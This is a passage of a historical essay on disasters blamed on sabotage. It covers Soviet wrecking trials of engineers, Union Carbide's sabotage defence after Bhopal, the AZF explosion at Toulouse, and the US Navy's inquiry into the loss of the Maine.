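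Soviet industry was already growing unevenly. EBSCO's *Shakhty Case Debuts Show Trials in Moscow* blames haste and the central planners for this, and adds that nobody could admit that Stalin's plan might be at fault. Then Yevgeny Yevdokimov of the secret police (the OGPU) reported a conspiracy among engineers at Shakhty, a coal-mining town in the North Caucasus.

The trial opened in Moscow on 18 May 1928. The 53 accused were mining engineers and technicians, including three Germans and the national head of the coal industry. According to Solomon's *Shakhty Trial*, OGPU officials in the mining district had fabricated the conspiracy. The alleged crimes included wasting capital, raising costs, lowering the quality of production and mistreating workers. All of these happen in badly run mines without any conspiracy, and they had presumably happened at Shakhty, so the prosecution could point to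 real failings and only had to invent the reason for them.

The prosecution attributed the engineers' alleged sabotage to sponsors abroad. Spartacus Educational's *Shakhty Trial* recounts that the prosecutor, Nikolai Krylenko, described a network with centres in Moscow, Warsaw, Berlin and Paris. Its couriers supposedly brought money and instructions from the former owners, who had lost the mines in the revolution. Without these sponsors, the prosecution would have found it hard to explain why well-paid engineers wanted to ruin the mines that employed them.

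The evidence consisted of confessions. Eugene Lyons, an American reporter whom Vidumsky cites, wrote that ten of the accused had confessed before the trial and denounced others, while six more had confessed only their own guilt. Solomon counts 23 who declared themselves innocent and a few others who retracted their confessions in court. One man cried out that threats had driven him to distraction and that he hardly knew what he had signed. Another missed a day in court because, his lawyers said, he was hallucinating and had screamed in a padded cell about rifles pointing at his heart. Vidumsky says that almost all the defendants played their assigned parts, which is hard to reconcile with 23 pleas of innocence.

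The court acquitted only four people, so it must have convicted at least 19 who had declared themselves innocent. *On May 18, 1928, the trial in the "Shakhty Case" began* (2026), published by the Donetsk regional government in Ukraine, lists the sentences. Four defendants received suspended sentences, nine received one to three years in prison, and most of the others received four to ten. The court sentenced eleven to death. Five of them were shot on 9 July, and the government commuted the other six sentences.

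In April, five weeks before the trial began, Stalin told a meeting of Party leaders that bourgeois experts and former coal owners had plotted an "economic counter-revolution". His remedies were to give the red directors full authority over their factories, to train new engineers from the working class and to inspect industry more closely. Solomon adds that the trial served as a warning to moderates in the leadership, such as Alexei Rykov and Nikolai Bukharin, who wanted slower industrialisation.

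According to the Donetsk government's account, the theory of economic counter-revolution shifted blame for accidents that forced industrialisation had caused. This can only be part of the explanation, because most of the breakdowns of the first five-year plan (1928–1932) were still to come when the engineers went on trial. Stalin probably gained more from discrediting people who opposed his next steps than from explaining past failures. But he also told the April meeting that such attacks would in all likelihood happen again. When mines and factories failed over the next few years, the public had already heard that saboteurs were to blame for such failures.

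### The Industrial Party and the crime of disagreeing with the plan

After the Shakhty case, the secret police looked for similar conspiracies everywhere. The authorities in Moscow rebuked a soap factory in Kazan for failing to make arrests. Official Soviet sources put the number of engineers arrested during the first five-year plan at 2,000, while a newspaper of the Mensheviks, a rival socialist party, put it at 7,000. Vidumsky thinks the true number cannot be known without more police records.

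The campaign peaked with the trial of the "Industrial Party" in November and December 1930. Prosecutors charged eight engineers with leading a secret organisation of about 2,000 others, which had supposedly planned to sabotage industry, seize power and let foreign armies invade. They also implicated Lawrence of Arabia. The only evidence was the defendants' own confessions and the testimony of other imprisoned engineers, some of whom had given it under torture. The court convicted all eight. Leonid Ramzin, the chief defendant, testified against himself and his colleagues for three hours on the opening day. He continued his research in prison and won a Stalin Prize in 1943.

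Prosecutors' evidence of hostility included engineering advice. Ramzin had argued that several small coal-burning power stations would serve the Dnieper region more cheaply than a giant dam. Prosecutors treated this advice to spend less as an offence, although they had accused the Shakhty engineers of wasting capital. An engineer who had warned that a project would fail was also the obvious suspect if it failed.

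Peter Palchinsky, a mining engineer, had given many such warnings. He was not a socialist, but he believed in central planning and had worked for the tsar, the provisional government and the Bolsheviks in turn. He urged the government not to build large hydroelectric dams before it had surveyed the rivers and worked out the cost of transmitting the power. He also criticised the high accident rates and shoddy housing under the five-year plan, and argued that workers produced more if they were healthy and decently housed. The secret police arrested him in April 1928 and shot him the following year, without a public trial. In 1930 the prosecution named him as an early leader of the Industrial Party, a convenient choice because he was dead and could not retract anything in court. His wife learned of his death from the newspaper reports.

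Meanwhile, it had become dangerous to say that a failure was not deliberate. In an April 1929 speech, Stalin attacked the moderates for blaming the country's troubles on accidental causes such as the "incompetence" of officials. He said this lulled the workers to sleep and helped the enemy. A mine director who reported an ordinary accident was therefore taking the moderates' side in a political dispute, whatever his own politics.

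### Why engineers stopped deciding, and why Stalin eased the campaign

An engineer who made a decision could later be accused of wrecking because of it. Zara Witkin, an American construction engineer, spent three days in 1932 going from office to office with his design for a simple timber depot because nobody would take responsibility for approving it. Witkin left the country in disgust, so his memoirs may exaggerate. But an official report from the Donbas coalfield in 1931 also said that specialists took the greatest care to avoid risks, and that even those who suggested an improvement waited for somebody else to carry it out. By mid-1931, about half of the engineers and technicians in the Donbas were in prison.

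Refugees whom Harvard researchers interviewed after the war remembered similar fears. A surveyor said he would never have worked in a factory, because an engineer there might be arrested over a badly made turbine. An engineer estimated an 80% chance that a director who missed the plan would lose his job and go on trial. These people had fled the Soviet Union and probably disliked it more than most who stayed, and the 80% is a guess. Still, the fear had practical effects. An engineer who is afraid to change a blast furnace will also hesitate to shut it down when it looks dangerous, so the campaign may well have caused some of the accidents for which people were then punished. Central planning also slowed decisions, because even small changes to a production method needed approval from above, so it is hard to say how much of the paralysis came from fear.

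By the summer of 1930 the economy was in chaos. Food was running out, factories could not get materials, and the government had caused severe inflation. In 1931 the government eased its treatment of engineers and other specialists. Prosecutors in the Moscow region brought 1,620 wrecking cases from January to September but only 56 from October to December. Officials reviewed imprisoned engineers' appeals for clemency and sent many of the engineers back to their old jobs. The newspaper of the industrial administration attacked the indiscriminate arrest of specialists. The state also raised engineers' pay and gave them better food and housing.

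Vidumsky argues that the leaders released the engineers because they were desperate to get industry working again, and the timing supports this. Stalin never said that the charges had been false. In a speech of June 1931, he claimed that the state had smashed the active wreckers and that many engineers who once sympathised with them had come over to its side. He could therefore release the engineers without admitting that he had blamed innocent people.

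The change did not end wrecking trials. In 1933, a Moscow court tried six British engineers from Metropolitan-Vickers, a Manchester company that supplied equipment to Soviet power stations, and a group of their Soviet colleagues. Prosecutors accused them of spying and of damaging the turbines and other machinery they had come to install. One of the British engineers, William MacDonald, pleaded guilty, withdrew his confession in court and later returned to it. The court imprisoned MacDonald and Leslie Thornton, ordered three others out of the country and acquitted the sixth. Britain responded by banning most Soviet imports. Within months, the Soviet government released the two prisoners and Britain lifted the ban.

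### From explosion to conviction at Kemerovo

On 22 September 1936, a methane explosion in the Central Mine at Kemerovo, in the Kuzbass coalfield of western Siberia, killed ten miners and severely injured fifteen. According to *Specialists, Spies, "Special Settlers", and Prisoners of War* (Landau, 2015), the authorities already knew that Kuzbass coal formed gas and tended to ignite by itself, and that another gas explosion had struck Kemerovo in 1931. Reported accidents in the coalfield rose from almost 6,000 that year to more than 20,000 in 1936. The death rate stayed at about 2.5 per 1,000 workers, so part of the increase probably reflects a larger workforce or better reporting.

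Engineers also knew that filling the spaces left by mined coal would reduce the danger in the deeper seams, but only 40% of the necessary timber was available. Pillars of coal left to hold up the rock gave off gas and caught fire. A ministerial commission ordered the mines to fill the spaces with clay. But some shafts at Prokopyevsk, elsewhere in the coalfield, got permission to let the rock cave in for a "transitional period" because steelworks in the Urals urgently needed their coal.

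After the explosion, local Party officials and the secret police (by then the NKVD) set up a commission of inquiry. Landau writes that they cared more about allocating blame than about finding the causes. Before the inquiry finished, the NKVD arrested leading engineers and the head of the mine's administration. This helped the local Party officials, who had pressed for more coal and could now offer angry miners someone to blame. The police gained too, because a conspiracy, unlike an accident, counted as a success for them. Nikolai Yezhov took over the NKVD four days after the explosion and soon began a much larger hunt for enemies.

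Confessions then took the place of the missing technical findings. Emil Stickling, a German engineer, admitted the charges in a closed session after interrogators threatened to execute his Russian wife. Papers Past's *MOSCOW TRIAL* reports that some defendants admitted in open session that they had neglected to ventilate the mines. The confessions presented poor ventilation as part of the attack, whereas an inquiry would normally treat it as an enabling condition. The prosecution therefore did not need to hide the mine's defects, since it could use each one as further evidence of wrecking.

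Other testimony is harder to take seriously. According to a press report of November 1936, Papers Past's *SABOTAGE ADMITTED*, the defendant Leonenko said that the plotters had promised him a car, a flat, a gramophone and a camera, but that he "only received the camera". The prosecutors also had to explain why anyone would want to kill miners. Molotov (1937), then head of the government, called the wreckers "Trotskyite-fascist agents". According to Hansen (1946), the prosecutor at Novosibirsk said that they wanted to turn the workers against the Soviet government. Hansen calls the charges absurd. As a follower of the exiled communist leader Leon Trotsky, he had an obvious interest in the matter, but Landau's evidence about the mines supports him.

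The Novosibirsk court sentenced all nine defendants to death in November. The authorities later spared three, including Stickling, and executed the other six. Prosecutors in Moscow gained the most from the case, because several engineers from the coalfield testified in a larger trial in January 1937, where the main defendants included Georgy Pyatakov, the country's deputy head of heavy industry. Hansen quotes Trotsky's view that the authorities had organised the Novosibirsk trial especially to reach Pyatakov. Trotsky said he had inferred this from the situation, and he was himself the alleged mastermind of the plot, but the order of events fits his explanation.

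In the following years, the mines used more clay filling and installed iron plates and other protection, and the number of accidents fell until the early 1940s. These measures would not have stopped an engineer who wanted to cause an explosion, so some of the people running the mines seem to have still believed in the technical explanation. Officials could still say that accidents had fallen because they had removed the wreckers.

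### How the charge reached the managers

Managers could blame wreckers for a shortage or a broken machine, but this became risky once Stalin had given the communist managers known as red directors full authority over their factories. During the first five-year plan, the number of engineers in industry grew from about 18,000 to 74,000, most of them newly trained and loyal to the state. By 1936 the old specialists were a small minority, and it was hard to blame them for everything that went wrong. When a mine exploded, people would now question what its communist managers had done.

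After the trials of 1936 and 1937, workers could also use the charge of wrecking against their superiors. Miners had long complained about defective machines and low safety standards, although they knew they could be punished for openly questioning government measures. If they called these faults wrecking, they were repeating what the newspapers said. A director who blamed wreckers could then be accused of carelessness or complicity for having worked beside them for years without noticing.

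Good results did not protect managers either. Molotov told the Central Committee in 1937 that heavy industry had exceeded its production plan for three years despite the wreckers. By that logic, a manager could not clear himself by meeting his targets. Landau writes that the authorities arrested or executed more than 70% of leading personnel in the Kuzbass after 1938. Krylenko, who had prosecuted the Shakhty engineers, was arrested in 1938 and shot.

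### Did the leaders believe their own charges?

Historians broadly agree that the conspiracies did not exist, but disagree about why the state accused people of them. Vidumsky reviews the main explanations. Sheila Fitzpatrick argued in 1974 that Stalin used the trials of engineers to stir up class conflict and to attack his opponents in the Party. Kendall Bailes put more weight on the struggle within the leadership, where any link to the "wreckers" damaged the moderates. Nicholas Lampert added that terror frightened engineers into obedience. In all three accounts, Stalin and his allies used the charges deliberately.

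Stalin's private letters, published after these historians wrote, support this view. In late August 1930, he wrote that Ramzin must be arrested and that the Central Committee must receive all the testimonies. He also dictated how the police should present them to the public. In October, after reading Ramzin's testimony, he named more people to interrogate and the subjects to concentrate on, steering the investigation towards a result he had already described.

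The October letter is also the best evidence that Stalin believed at least part of the story. Writing privately to the head of the secret police, he said that the most interesting part of the testimony was the planned foreign invasion, especially its timing. If he had known the invasion was a fiction, he would have had no reason to wonder when it was coming, though he might have been telling the police which details to produce. Historians including James Harris think that Soviet leaders sincerely overestimated the threats against them. They did have real enemies. Landau notes that by 1936 Hitler was in power, Germany had remilitarised the Rhineland and civil war had broken out in Spain.

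Torture may explain how both could be true. If Stalin suspected an invasion plot and told his police to ask about it, frightened prisoners would describe one, and their confessions would seem to confirm his suspicion. In the first section's grid, the interrogators' claim was an invention, while Stalin's might have been an honest misattribution.

The leadership's behaviour suggests this fear had limits. In June 1928, the secret police reported that they suspected 20 of the 40 engineers in Smolensk, but asked to remove them gradually so that industry would not run short of engineers. The state put N. I. Khrustalev, a convicted wrecker, in charge of engineering on the White Sea Canal, its largest canal project. Armed guards make a saboteur less dangerous, but he can still miscalculate a lock on purpose. These decisions and the sudden drop in cases in 1931 suggest that many officials did not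 think the engineers were very dangerous. They are weaker evidence of what Stalin believed, particularly by 1936.

Hiroaki Kuromiya argues that leaders started the class war in industry to mobilise support for rapid industrialisation, and that it succeeded because many workers were enthusiastic. Crowds marched past the courthouse during the Industrial Party trial and chanted "Death! Death! Death!" But marches and letters to newspapers are weak evidence of what people thought. After Kemerovo, workers wrote letters demanding "merciless punishment", but they wrote them collectively under the local Party committee's supervision. Party records of miners complaining about safety are more convincing, because those miners took a risk by speaking. The records show that the anger was real, but the miners were complaining about broken equipment and missing work clothes, which were the responsibility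 of the state that employed them.

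## Sabotage as a company's defence: Bhopal and Toulouse

Soviet prosecutors could count on the judges and the newspapers, but a company that blames a saboteur has to convince judges it doesn't control, while the victims' lawyers try to prove the opposite. If it succeeds, it can gain sympathy and, in many legal systems, escape liability altogether because somebody else deliberately caused the harm.

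### What a saboteur is worth in court

To win damages, a victim usually has to show that the defendant's fault caused the harm. If a third person deliberately did the damage, a court may decide that this act broke the chain of causation between the defendant's fault and the injury, making the third person liable instead of the defendant.

The defence generally fails if the defendant should have foreseen the act and guarded against it. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a client's house went out to buy wallpaper and left the door unlocked. A thief entered and stole jewellery. The court held the decorator liable for the loss because the purpose of locking the door was to keep thieves out.

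Sabotage matters even more under strict liability, where the operator of something dangerous has to pay for the harm it does even if nobody was careless. English law has long made an exception for the act of a stranger. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), the judges did not hold the occupier of a building liable for a flood after somebody maliciously blocked a washbasin and left the tap running. In *Paying for Bhopal*, an article very hostile to Union Carbide, Mokhiber (1985) called sabotage the company's only effective defence against strict liability.

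Blaming a disloyal employee helps a company less than blaming an outsider, because employers are often liable for what their workers do on the job. They may escape liability if the worker was pursuing a private grudge. A court can also find that a disaster had more than one cause and hold both parties liable, the saboteur for triggering it and the company for the conditions that made it possible.

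### Union Carbide's position, 1985 to 1988

On the night of 2 December 1984, more than 40 tons of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a very toxic chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from a plant in Bhopal in central India. The gas reportedly killed close to 3,800 people immediately, according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), and injured or disabled many thousands more. The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, in which the American Union Carbide Corporation held a 50.9% stake. It is widely accepted that water got into MIC storage tank 610 and started a reaction that heated the contents until gas burst through the safety valve. People still disagree about how the water got in.

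Union Carbide published its first report in March 1985, after a team had spent eight days at the plant. *Bhopal* (1985), a summary in an engineering bulletin, lists the two routes the team proposed for the water. Someone could have connected a water supply to the tank's nitrogen line, by mistake or on purpose, or the water could have come from filter pipes that workers had washed shortly before the leak.

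According to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls 'Deliberate' Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*, the company's chairman, Warren Anderson, said at the press briefing that the cause "could have been a deliberate action" but also "I can't impute malice here at all." The head of the team, Ron Van Mynen, suggested that a worker might have attached a hose to the water outlet instead of the nitrogen outlet. Jackson Browning, the vice-president for health and safety, thought this unlikely because the outlets had different colours and sizes. The executives also admitted that several safety systems had not been working. Anderson blamed the Indian staff for this and said that the parent company had delegated most safety matters to its subsidiaries. At this stage, the company's defence relied at least as much on its corporate structure as on the possibility of sabotage.

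Union Carbide became much more confident in its sabotage claim over the following months. That spring, it raised the possibility of sabotage in a filing to a state inquiry in India. In November, Browning told a conference in London that "we have all but ruled out anything but a deliberate act." In the same talk, he conceded that the plant had been breaking safety rules since July 1984 (news report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education, 1985). Anderson then told employees that a deliberate act by "a person on the scene" was the only plausible explanation. Nobody at the company had suggested who might have had a motive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians*.

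It is hard to see what new evidence justified the change. In public, the executives still argued, roughly as they had in March, that so much water could not have got into a sealed tank by accident. They may have had evidence they weren't ready to publish. The Los Angeles Times' *Water in Tank Blamed for Bhopal Toxic Gas Disaster* reported the company investigators' complaint in March that they couldn't promptly interview the people involved, and the investigators may have learned more since. But the company also had a hearing in January 1986, when it would ask an American judge to send the victims' claims to India. Several lawyers thought it was taking an aggressive line to push the Indian government, which had already turned down $300 million, into a settlement.

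Some Union Carbide people in the United States had suggested that the culprit was a Sikh terrorist. The idea was topical because Sikh bodyguards had assassinated the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, about a month before the leak. Weisman, in *Bhopal sabotage still considered possibility*, asked the plant manager, J. Mukund, about it, and he said there was "no reason to believe" it. Mukund did favour sabotage as the explanation, as did the production manager, S. P. Choudhary, who said they could find no other way the leak could have happened. Both men faced criminal charges over the leak, so that explanation would have helped them as well as the company. This makes it more significant that Mukund rejected the terrorist theory and admitted there was "no direct evidence" of sabotage.

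The company's investigation then turned to one disgruntled employee, *Time* reported. According to an earlier story in the London *Times*, he might have wanted to spoil a batch of the chemical after a row with his supervisor. By this time the American judge had sent the case to India, where the government was suing for $3 billion. In December 1986, Union Carbide filed a counterclaim in the Bhopal District Court. The company blamed sabotage by disgruntled employees and argued that the national and state governments should bear some of the liability, according to UPI's *Carbide Files Counterclaim on Liability in Gas Disaster*.

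Later that month, India's Supreme Court greatly weakened this defence. In *M.C. Mehta v Union of India*, a case about a gas leak in Delhi, it held that a company carrying on a hazardous activity must compensate everyone it harms, with none of the exceptions that English law allowed. Under that rule, proving sabotage would presumably not have helped Union Carbide. In April 1988, the High Court of Madhya Pradesh relied on the rule when it ordered the company to pay the victims interim compensation. But Union Carbide settled the case for $470 million in 1989, before any court had applied the rule to it in a final judgment or any civil trial had decided how the water got in.

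A defence can be worth money in negotiations even if it will probably lose in court. Suppose India was otherwise certain to win the full $3 billion, and the sabotage defence had a 20% chance of defeating the claim. The defence would then reduce the expected award by $600 million, more than the company eventually paid. The 20% is invented, and the settlement had many other causes, including doubts about whether the American parent was liable for its subsidiary's plant. But the company had good reason to keep arguing sabotage whether or not it expected a judge to agree.

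### The evidence for a disgruntled worker

The fullest version of the sabotage theory came in May 1988, when Ashok Kalelkar of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little presented a paper at a chemical engineering conference in London. *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (Bloch and Vaughen, 2024) reports that Union Carbide and Arthur D. Little released the paper together, and that Union Carbide used it to publish information that had become available since 1985. The paper is detailed, but it is best read as the case for the defendant, Union Carbide.

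Kalelkar first argued that water from the pipe washing could not have reached the tank. The water would have had to fill a long run of pipe and rise several feet, but open drain points near the workers were letting it out. Investigators who later drilled into the pipe at a low point found it dry.

He then set out the evidence that somebody had connected a hose directly to the tank. One witness remembered that on the morning after the leak, a pressure gauge was missing from tank 610 and a hose was lying nearby with water running out of it. Entries in the plant's logs appeared to have been altered. Kalelkar also thought that the operators had moved some MIC out of the tank shortly before the gas escaped, which they might have done if they had discovered the water and were trying to remove it. He concluded that a disgruntled worker had gone to the tank around the change of shift, when nobody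 else was there, unscrewed the gauge and attached the hose. On this account, the worker wanted to ruin the batch and didn't know that he would kill anyone, and his colleagues later covered up what they knew.

The theory that a worker meant only to spoil the batch is better than the terrorism theory, partly because it requires the culprit to know less. Srinivas Varadarajan, who led the Indian government's scientific investigation, objected that the safety manuals found at the plant did not mention the danger of water reacting with stored MIC. "Why would a saboteur know any more than your own employees?" he asked the Los Angeles Times. That is a strong objection to the theory of a plot to poison the city, but a worker could have known that water would spoil the batch without knowing that it could cause a disaster. Mukund told Weisman that managers routinely reminded workers to keep water away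 from MIC because the two formed solids that blocked the equipment.

The route is also plausible. Mukund showed Weisman a group of pipes at the tank and said it would have been easy to connect a hose there.

The evidence about people is weaker because it depends on the memories of plant workers, most of whom had something to lose. Kalelkar thought many of them were lying to hide a colleague's sabotage, but they would have had just as much reason to hide a mistake of their own. The altered logs and the attempt to move the MIC show at most that the operators knew something was wrong and didn't want to admit it. The hose could equally have belonged to somebody trying to clean the equipment. The missing gauge is harder to explain innocently, but it could have come off for some other reason, and its importance depends on a witness who was never cross-examined in a civil court. The paper also didn't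 name the worker, so he couldn't offer an alibi.

### The pipe-washing account

Indian investigators and many of the workers gave a different explanation. On the evening of the leak, workers were flushing pipes with water some 60 metres from the tank. Nobody had first inserted slip blinds, the metal discs normally used to seal off the rest of the piping. According to Shrivastava, in *Long-term recovery from the Bhopal crisis*, the water passed through into the MIC storage system.

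For this to happen, several valves between the workers and the tank must have been leaking or partly open, and there is independent evidence that at least some were. Operators tried and failed to pressurise tank 610 with nitrogen on 30 November, and it still wasn't holding pressure the next day, so gas was escaping somewhere. *Bhopal* takes this as a sign that water entered by the route through which the nitrogen escaped. The government scientists' study, *Report on Scientific Studies on the Factors Related to Bhopal Toxic Gas* (Varadarajan, Doraiswamy and colleagues, 1985), described washing the tank's pipes with water as an accepted routine, in a passage that Bloch and Vaughen quote. The study also found that staff had left the tank without positive nitrogen pressure for about six weeks.

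The main difficulty is distance, because Choudhary told Weisman that the water would have had to travel through 152 metres of pipe and that there was not enough pressure to push it that far. If Kalelkar was right that the pipe was dry two months later, that is another problem, though not necessarily a decisive one, because hot gas had since rushed through part of the same system.

The two sides also disagreed about how much water was in the tank. Union Carbide's chemists analysed what was left in it, reproduced the main components in experiments and worked backwards to an estimate of 450 to 900 kg of water. The company argued that this was too much to have entered by accident. Varadarajan replied that a little water and a trace of iron would have been enough to start the reaction. Both could be right, because more water could have taken part in the reaction than was needed to start it. Shrivastava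 adds that some water may have entered later, when staff drenched the equipment to stop the leak. Even the company's estimate doesn't rule out an accident, since investigators believed one of the hoses might have been running for hours.

Bloch and Vaughen propose a third explanation, that somebody put water into the pipes near the tank but meant no harm. In their account, Union Carbide's design standards called for stainless steel, but the engineers in Bhopal saved money by using carbon steel for the pipes and valves that vented the tanks. This was acceptable as long as a constant flow of nitrogen kept out moist air. Later, the pumps that moved MIC to the pesticide unit proved unreliable, and operators began to push it out with nitrogen pressure instead. To build pressure, they had to close the vent valve, which stopped the flow of nitrogen. The pipes rusted, and the rust turned MIC vapour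 into a solid that clogged the valves. Workers then had to wash the solid out with water.

By the end of October 1984, the vent valve on tank 610 was probably so clogged that it wouldn't close properly. The tank therefore couldn't hold pressure, and the operators couldn't use the 41 tonnes of MIC inside. To restart production, they would have had to clean the valve. If someone flushed it directly with water while the next valve was leaking too, the water would have run into the tank.

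This version doesn't depend on water travelling through the 152 metres of pipe or on a worker with a grudge. It could also explain the hose near the tank and the operators' reluctance to talk. But Bloch and Vaughen infer it from the condition of the valves, and they cite nobody who saw the flushing or admitted to it. They too describe it conditionally, as something that any attempt to flush the valve would have caused.

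None of the three explanations is proven. An accident seems more likely than sabotage, because staff already regularly put water into these pipes, while the alleged saboteur's motive rests on disputed testimony. According to BTW Media, the criminal court in Bhopal accepted that the water entered accidentally, by a route connected with the washing. But in 2016 Choudhary's lawyer was still telling a Bhopal court that the disaster was sabotage, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *India* records.

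### What was already switched off

Whoever or whatever let the water in, the plant had several safeguards that should have slowed the reaction or caught the gas. *Bhopal*, the National Research Council, Shrivastava and the Los Angeles Times between them give this picture of the night:

| Safeguard | What it was for | Its condition |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keeping the MIC near 0°C, so that any reaction would be slow | Off since June; the MIC was at about 15–20°C |
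| Temperature alarm | Warning operators that a tank was heating up | Disconnected |
| Vent gas scrubber | Neutralising escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby since October; too small for this leak, according to Indian investigators |
| Flare tower | Burning escaping gas | Out of service because of a corroded pipe |
| Water sprays | Dousing any gas that got out | Could not reach high enough; not designed for a release of this size |
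| Spare tank | Taking MIC from a tank in trouble | Empty and available, but nobody used it |

Even if a saboteur with a hose did start the reaction, that explains only why it started that night, not the plant's safety failures. The refrigeration had been off for about five months, while Union Carbide's sister plant in West Virginia never let its MIC get warmer than 5°C. The company admitted most of these failures in March 1985, at the same briefing where it first suggested a deliberate act.

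It also matters whether the company could have foreseen the danger. According to Mokhiber, a team of American experts sent by Union Carbide warned in May 1982 of a "serious potential for sizeable releases of toxic materials" at Bhopal. The Bhopal Medical Appeal, which campaigns for the victims, reports in *Rethinking Bhopal* that a September 1984 company survey of the West Virginia plant described how water leaking from a condenser could start a runaway reaction in the MIC tanks. Although the survey covered a different plant, a company that knows water can start such a reaction has to protect its tanks against water from any source. The same cooling and alarms would help whether the water came from a leaking condenser, a careless cleaner or an angry worker.

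It is less clear how much the safeguards would have helped if they had all been working. Cold MIC reacts more slowly, so refrigeration and an alarm would probably have given the operators more time. The scrubber may have been too small even in working order. This mattered in the lawsuit because switched-off equipment suggested that the managers in Bhopal were at fault, while undersized equipment suggested that whoever had designed the plant was. Mokhiber cites an Indian newspaper report that the American parent had designed it. A retired head of the Indian company also swore that the parent had insisted on large storage tanks when the Indian company wanted to store only small amounts of MIC.

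A saboteur would have helped the parent company with both problems. Sivasankaran Srivastava, Union Carbide's research director in Bhopal, told the Los Angeles Times that the government had to allege a design defect and the company had to defend the design, so "both sides have to say what they are saying."

### Toulouse, ten days after 11 September

On 21 September 2001, a warehouse exploded at the AZF fertilizer plant in Toulouse, in south-western France. The blast killed 31 people, injured thousands and left a crater 65 metres long. The plant belonged to Grande Paroisse, a subsidiary of the oil company Total. The warehouse held between 300 and 400 tonnes of ammonium nitrate that had failed quality checks. Ammonium nitrate is an ordinary fertilizer that can explode.

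Many people immediately suspected terrorists, since the attacks on New York and Washington had happened only ten days earlier. *A review on Toulouse accident trials* (Dechy, Gyenes and Merad, 2018) recounts that the prosecutor announced on 24 September that the explosion was 99% likely to have been an accident. He could hardly have known this after three days, and the announcement made people doubt that the investigation was objective. In August 2002, 65% of the inhabitants of Toulouse believed that it had been an attack. They did not need the company to suggest this, whereas at Bhopal the company promoted the sabotage theory and Indian officials rejected it.

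The court's experts ruled out terrorism and other malicious acts. In their final report in 2006, they concluded that subcontractors had accidentally mixed waste ammonium nitrate with waste from the plant's chlorine products. If they are even slightly damp, the two react at close to room temperature and produce trichloramine, a very unstable substance that can explode and set off the ammonium nitrate. The timing fitted, because workers had brought the last load into the warehouse less than half an hour before the blast. But nobody could prove that this load contained the chlorine compound.

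The company's defence concentrated on that gap. Its lawyers called the explosion a simple industrial accident, according to The Local, and questioned whether the experts' tests resembled what had happened in the warehouse. Others offered rival theories: some witnesses had heard two explosions, which suggested that something else had blown up first, and others had noticed electrical disturbances. Hecquet (2012), an independent chemist who appeared at the second trial, sharply criticised the court experts' methods. The scientific disagreement was real and extended beyond the company's lawyers.

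Grande Paroisse could use this disagreement without accusing anybody. The victims had chosen a criminal prosecution, in which the prosecutor had to prove the cause with certainty. A terrorist, an electrical fault or a gas leak was equally useful to the defence, as long as the court could not rule it out. Union Carbide faced civil claims and so had a greater need for a positive explanation. Total also had less money at stake in the trials, because it had already agreed to compensate for all the damage.

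The strategy worked at first. In November 2009, the Toulouse court acquitted Grande Paroisse and the former plant director, Serge Biechlin, citing "reasonable doubt" (Sommazi and Decorse, 2009, *Factory Chief Acquitted Over AZF Disaster That Killed 31*). The appeal court reversed the acquittals in September 2012. It sentenced Biechlin to three years in prison, two of them suspended (AFP, 2012, *France court upholds Total convictions over spill*), and fined the company the maximum €225,000. The judges held that Biechlin's negligence had "created or contributed to the situation" that caused the accident (Claims Journal, 2012). In particular, he had not made sure that the subcontractors understood what they were handling.

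In January 2015, France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, overturned the convictions, as Bloomberg Law's *French Court Erases Convictions of Total Subsidiary in 2001 Chemical Disaster* (2015) reported. One of the appeal judges had links to a victims' association, and the court also found fault with the evidence.

The third trial took place in Paris in 2017. According to Dechy and colleagues, the prosecutor gave up trying to prove the chemical explanation with complete certainty. He argued instead that the plant's managers had made an accident likely by neglecting good practice and breaking the rules. The court convicted Biechlin and Grande Paroisse again, finding that they had indirectly caused the deaths. Biechlin received a suspended sentence of 15 months and a fine of €10,000, and the company again received the maximum fine. The Cour de cassation rejected the last appeals in December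 2019, which made both convictions final.

It took more than 18 years to reach that point, and in 2018 Dechy and colleagues still saw no scientific consensus on what had set off the explosion. France and the European Union tightened their rules on hazardous plants in 2003 without waiting for a consensus. The European changes covered substandard ammonium nitrate of the kind in the warehouse, and the rules apply whether the danger comes from a careless subcontractor or a terrorist.

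## Armed forces that investigated their own disasters

At Bhopal and Toulouse, courts and government scientists could test the company's account. When a warship explodes, its navy usually controls the wreck, employs most of the experts and appoints the investigators. The US Navy did all three after explosions on the battleships *Maine* in 1898 and *Iowa* in 1989. The Russian navy had less control over the inquiry into the submarine *Kursk*, which sank in 2000.

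### The *Maine*, 1898

The *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour on the evening of 15 February 1898, killing 266 of the 354 men aboard. Cuba was a Spanish colony in revolt, and the ship was there to protect American interests. *How the Battleship Maine Was Destroyed* (Rickover, 1976) sets out who would be responsible for each possible cause. If the explosion was an accident or the act of a crew member, the captain, Charles Sigsbee, was responsible. If anyone else caused it, even Cuban rebels, Spain was at fault because it had a duty to keep visiting ships safe.

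In his first cable, Sigsbee asked the public to suspend judgement. Two days later he cabled that a mine had probably destroyed the ship, but that he could "only surmise this". The secretary of the navy, John Long, was inclined to believe it was an accident, as were most of the naval officers a Washington newspaper asked. Philip Alger, the Navy's leading expert on ordnance, told the same newspaper that no mine was known to have set off a ship's magazine (its ammunition store). He thought a coal fire more likely. Coal can ignite by itself, and the *Maine*'s bunkers were next to its magazines. On the cruiser *Cincinnati*, a bunker fire had already set fire to fittings inside a magazine.

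An accident of this kind would have embarrassed the whole Navy, which had chosen to put coal beside gunpowder. Two leading Republicans in Congress were already saying that the disaster proved the country should stop building battleships. Theodore Roosevelt, then Long's deputy and a keen supporter of a bigger fleet, complained that Alger was taking "the Spanish side". In *Why did the USS Maine explode?* (2023), Fahey, who works for the Navy's own history office, adds that a design flaw could have hurt recruitment as well as funding.

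The admiral commanding the *Maine*'s squadron set up a court of inquiry. He first proposed officers from his own flagship, none of them senior to Sigsbee, but somebody in Washington changed the list. The court's new president, Captain William Sampson, had headed the Navy's ordnance bureau. Captain French Chadwick had run the bureau that supplied its coal. Adolph Marix, who questioned the witnesses, had been second-in-command of the *Maine*. Long later said that he and his colleagues had chosen these men for their expertise. They certainly had it, but a coal fire that set off a magazine would have raised questions about the bureaus Sampson and Chadwick had run and the routines Marix had supervised.

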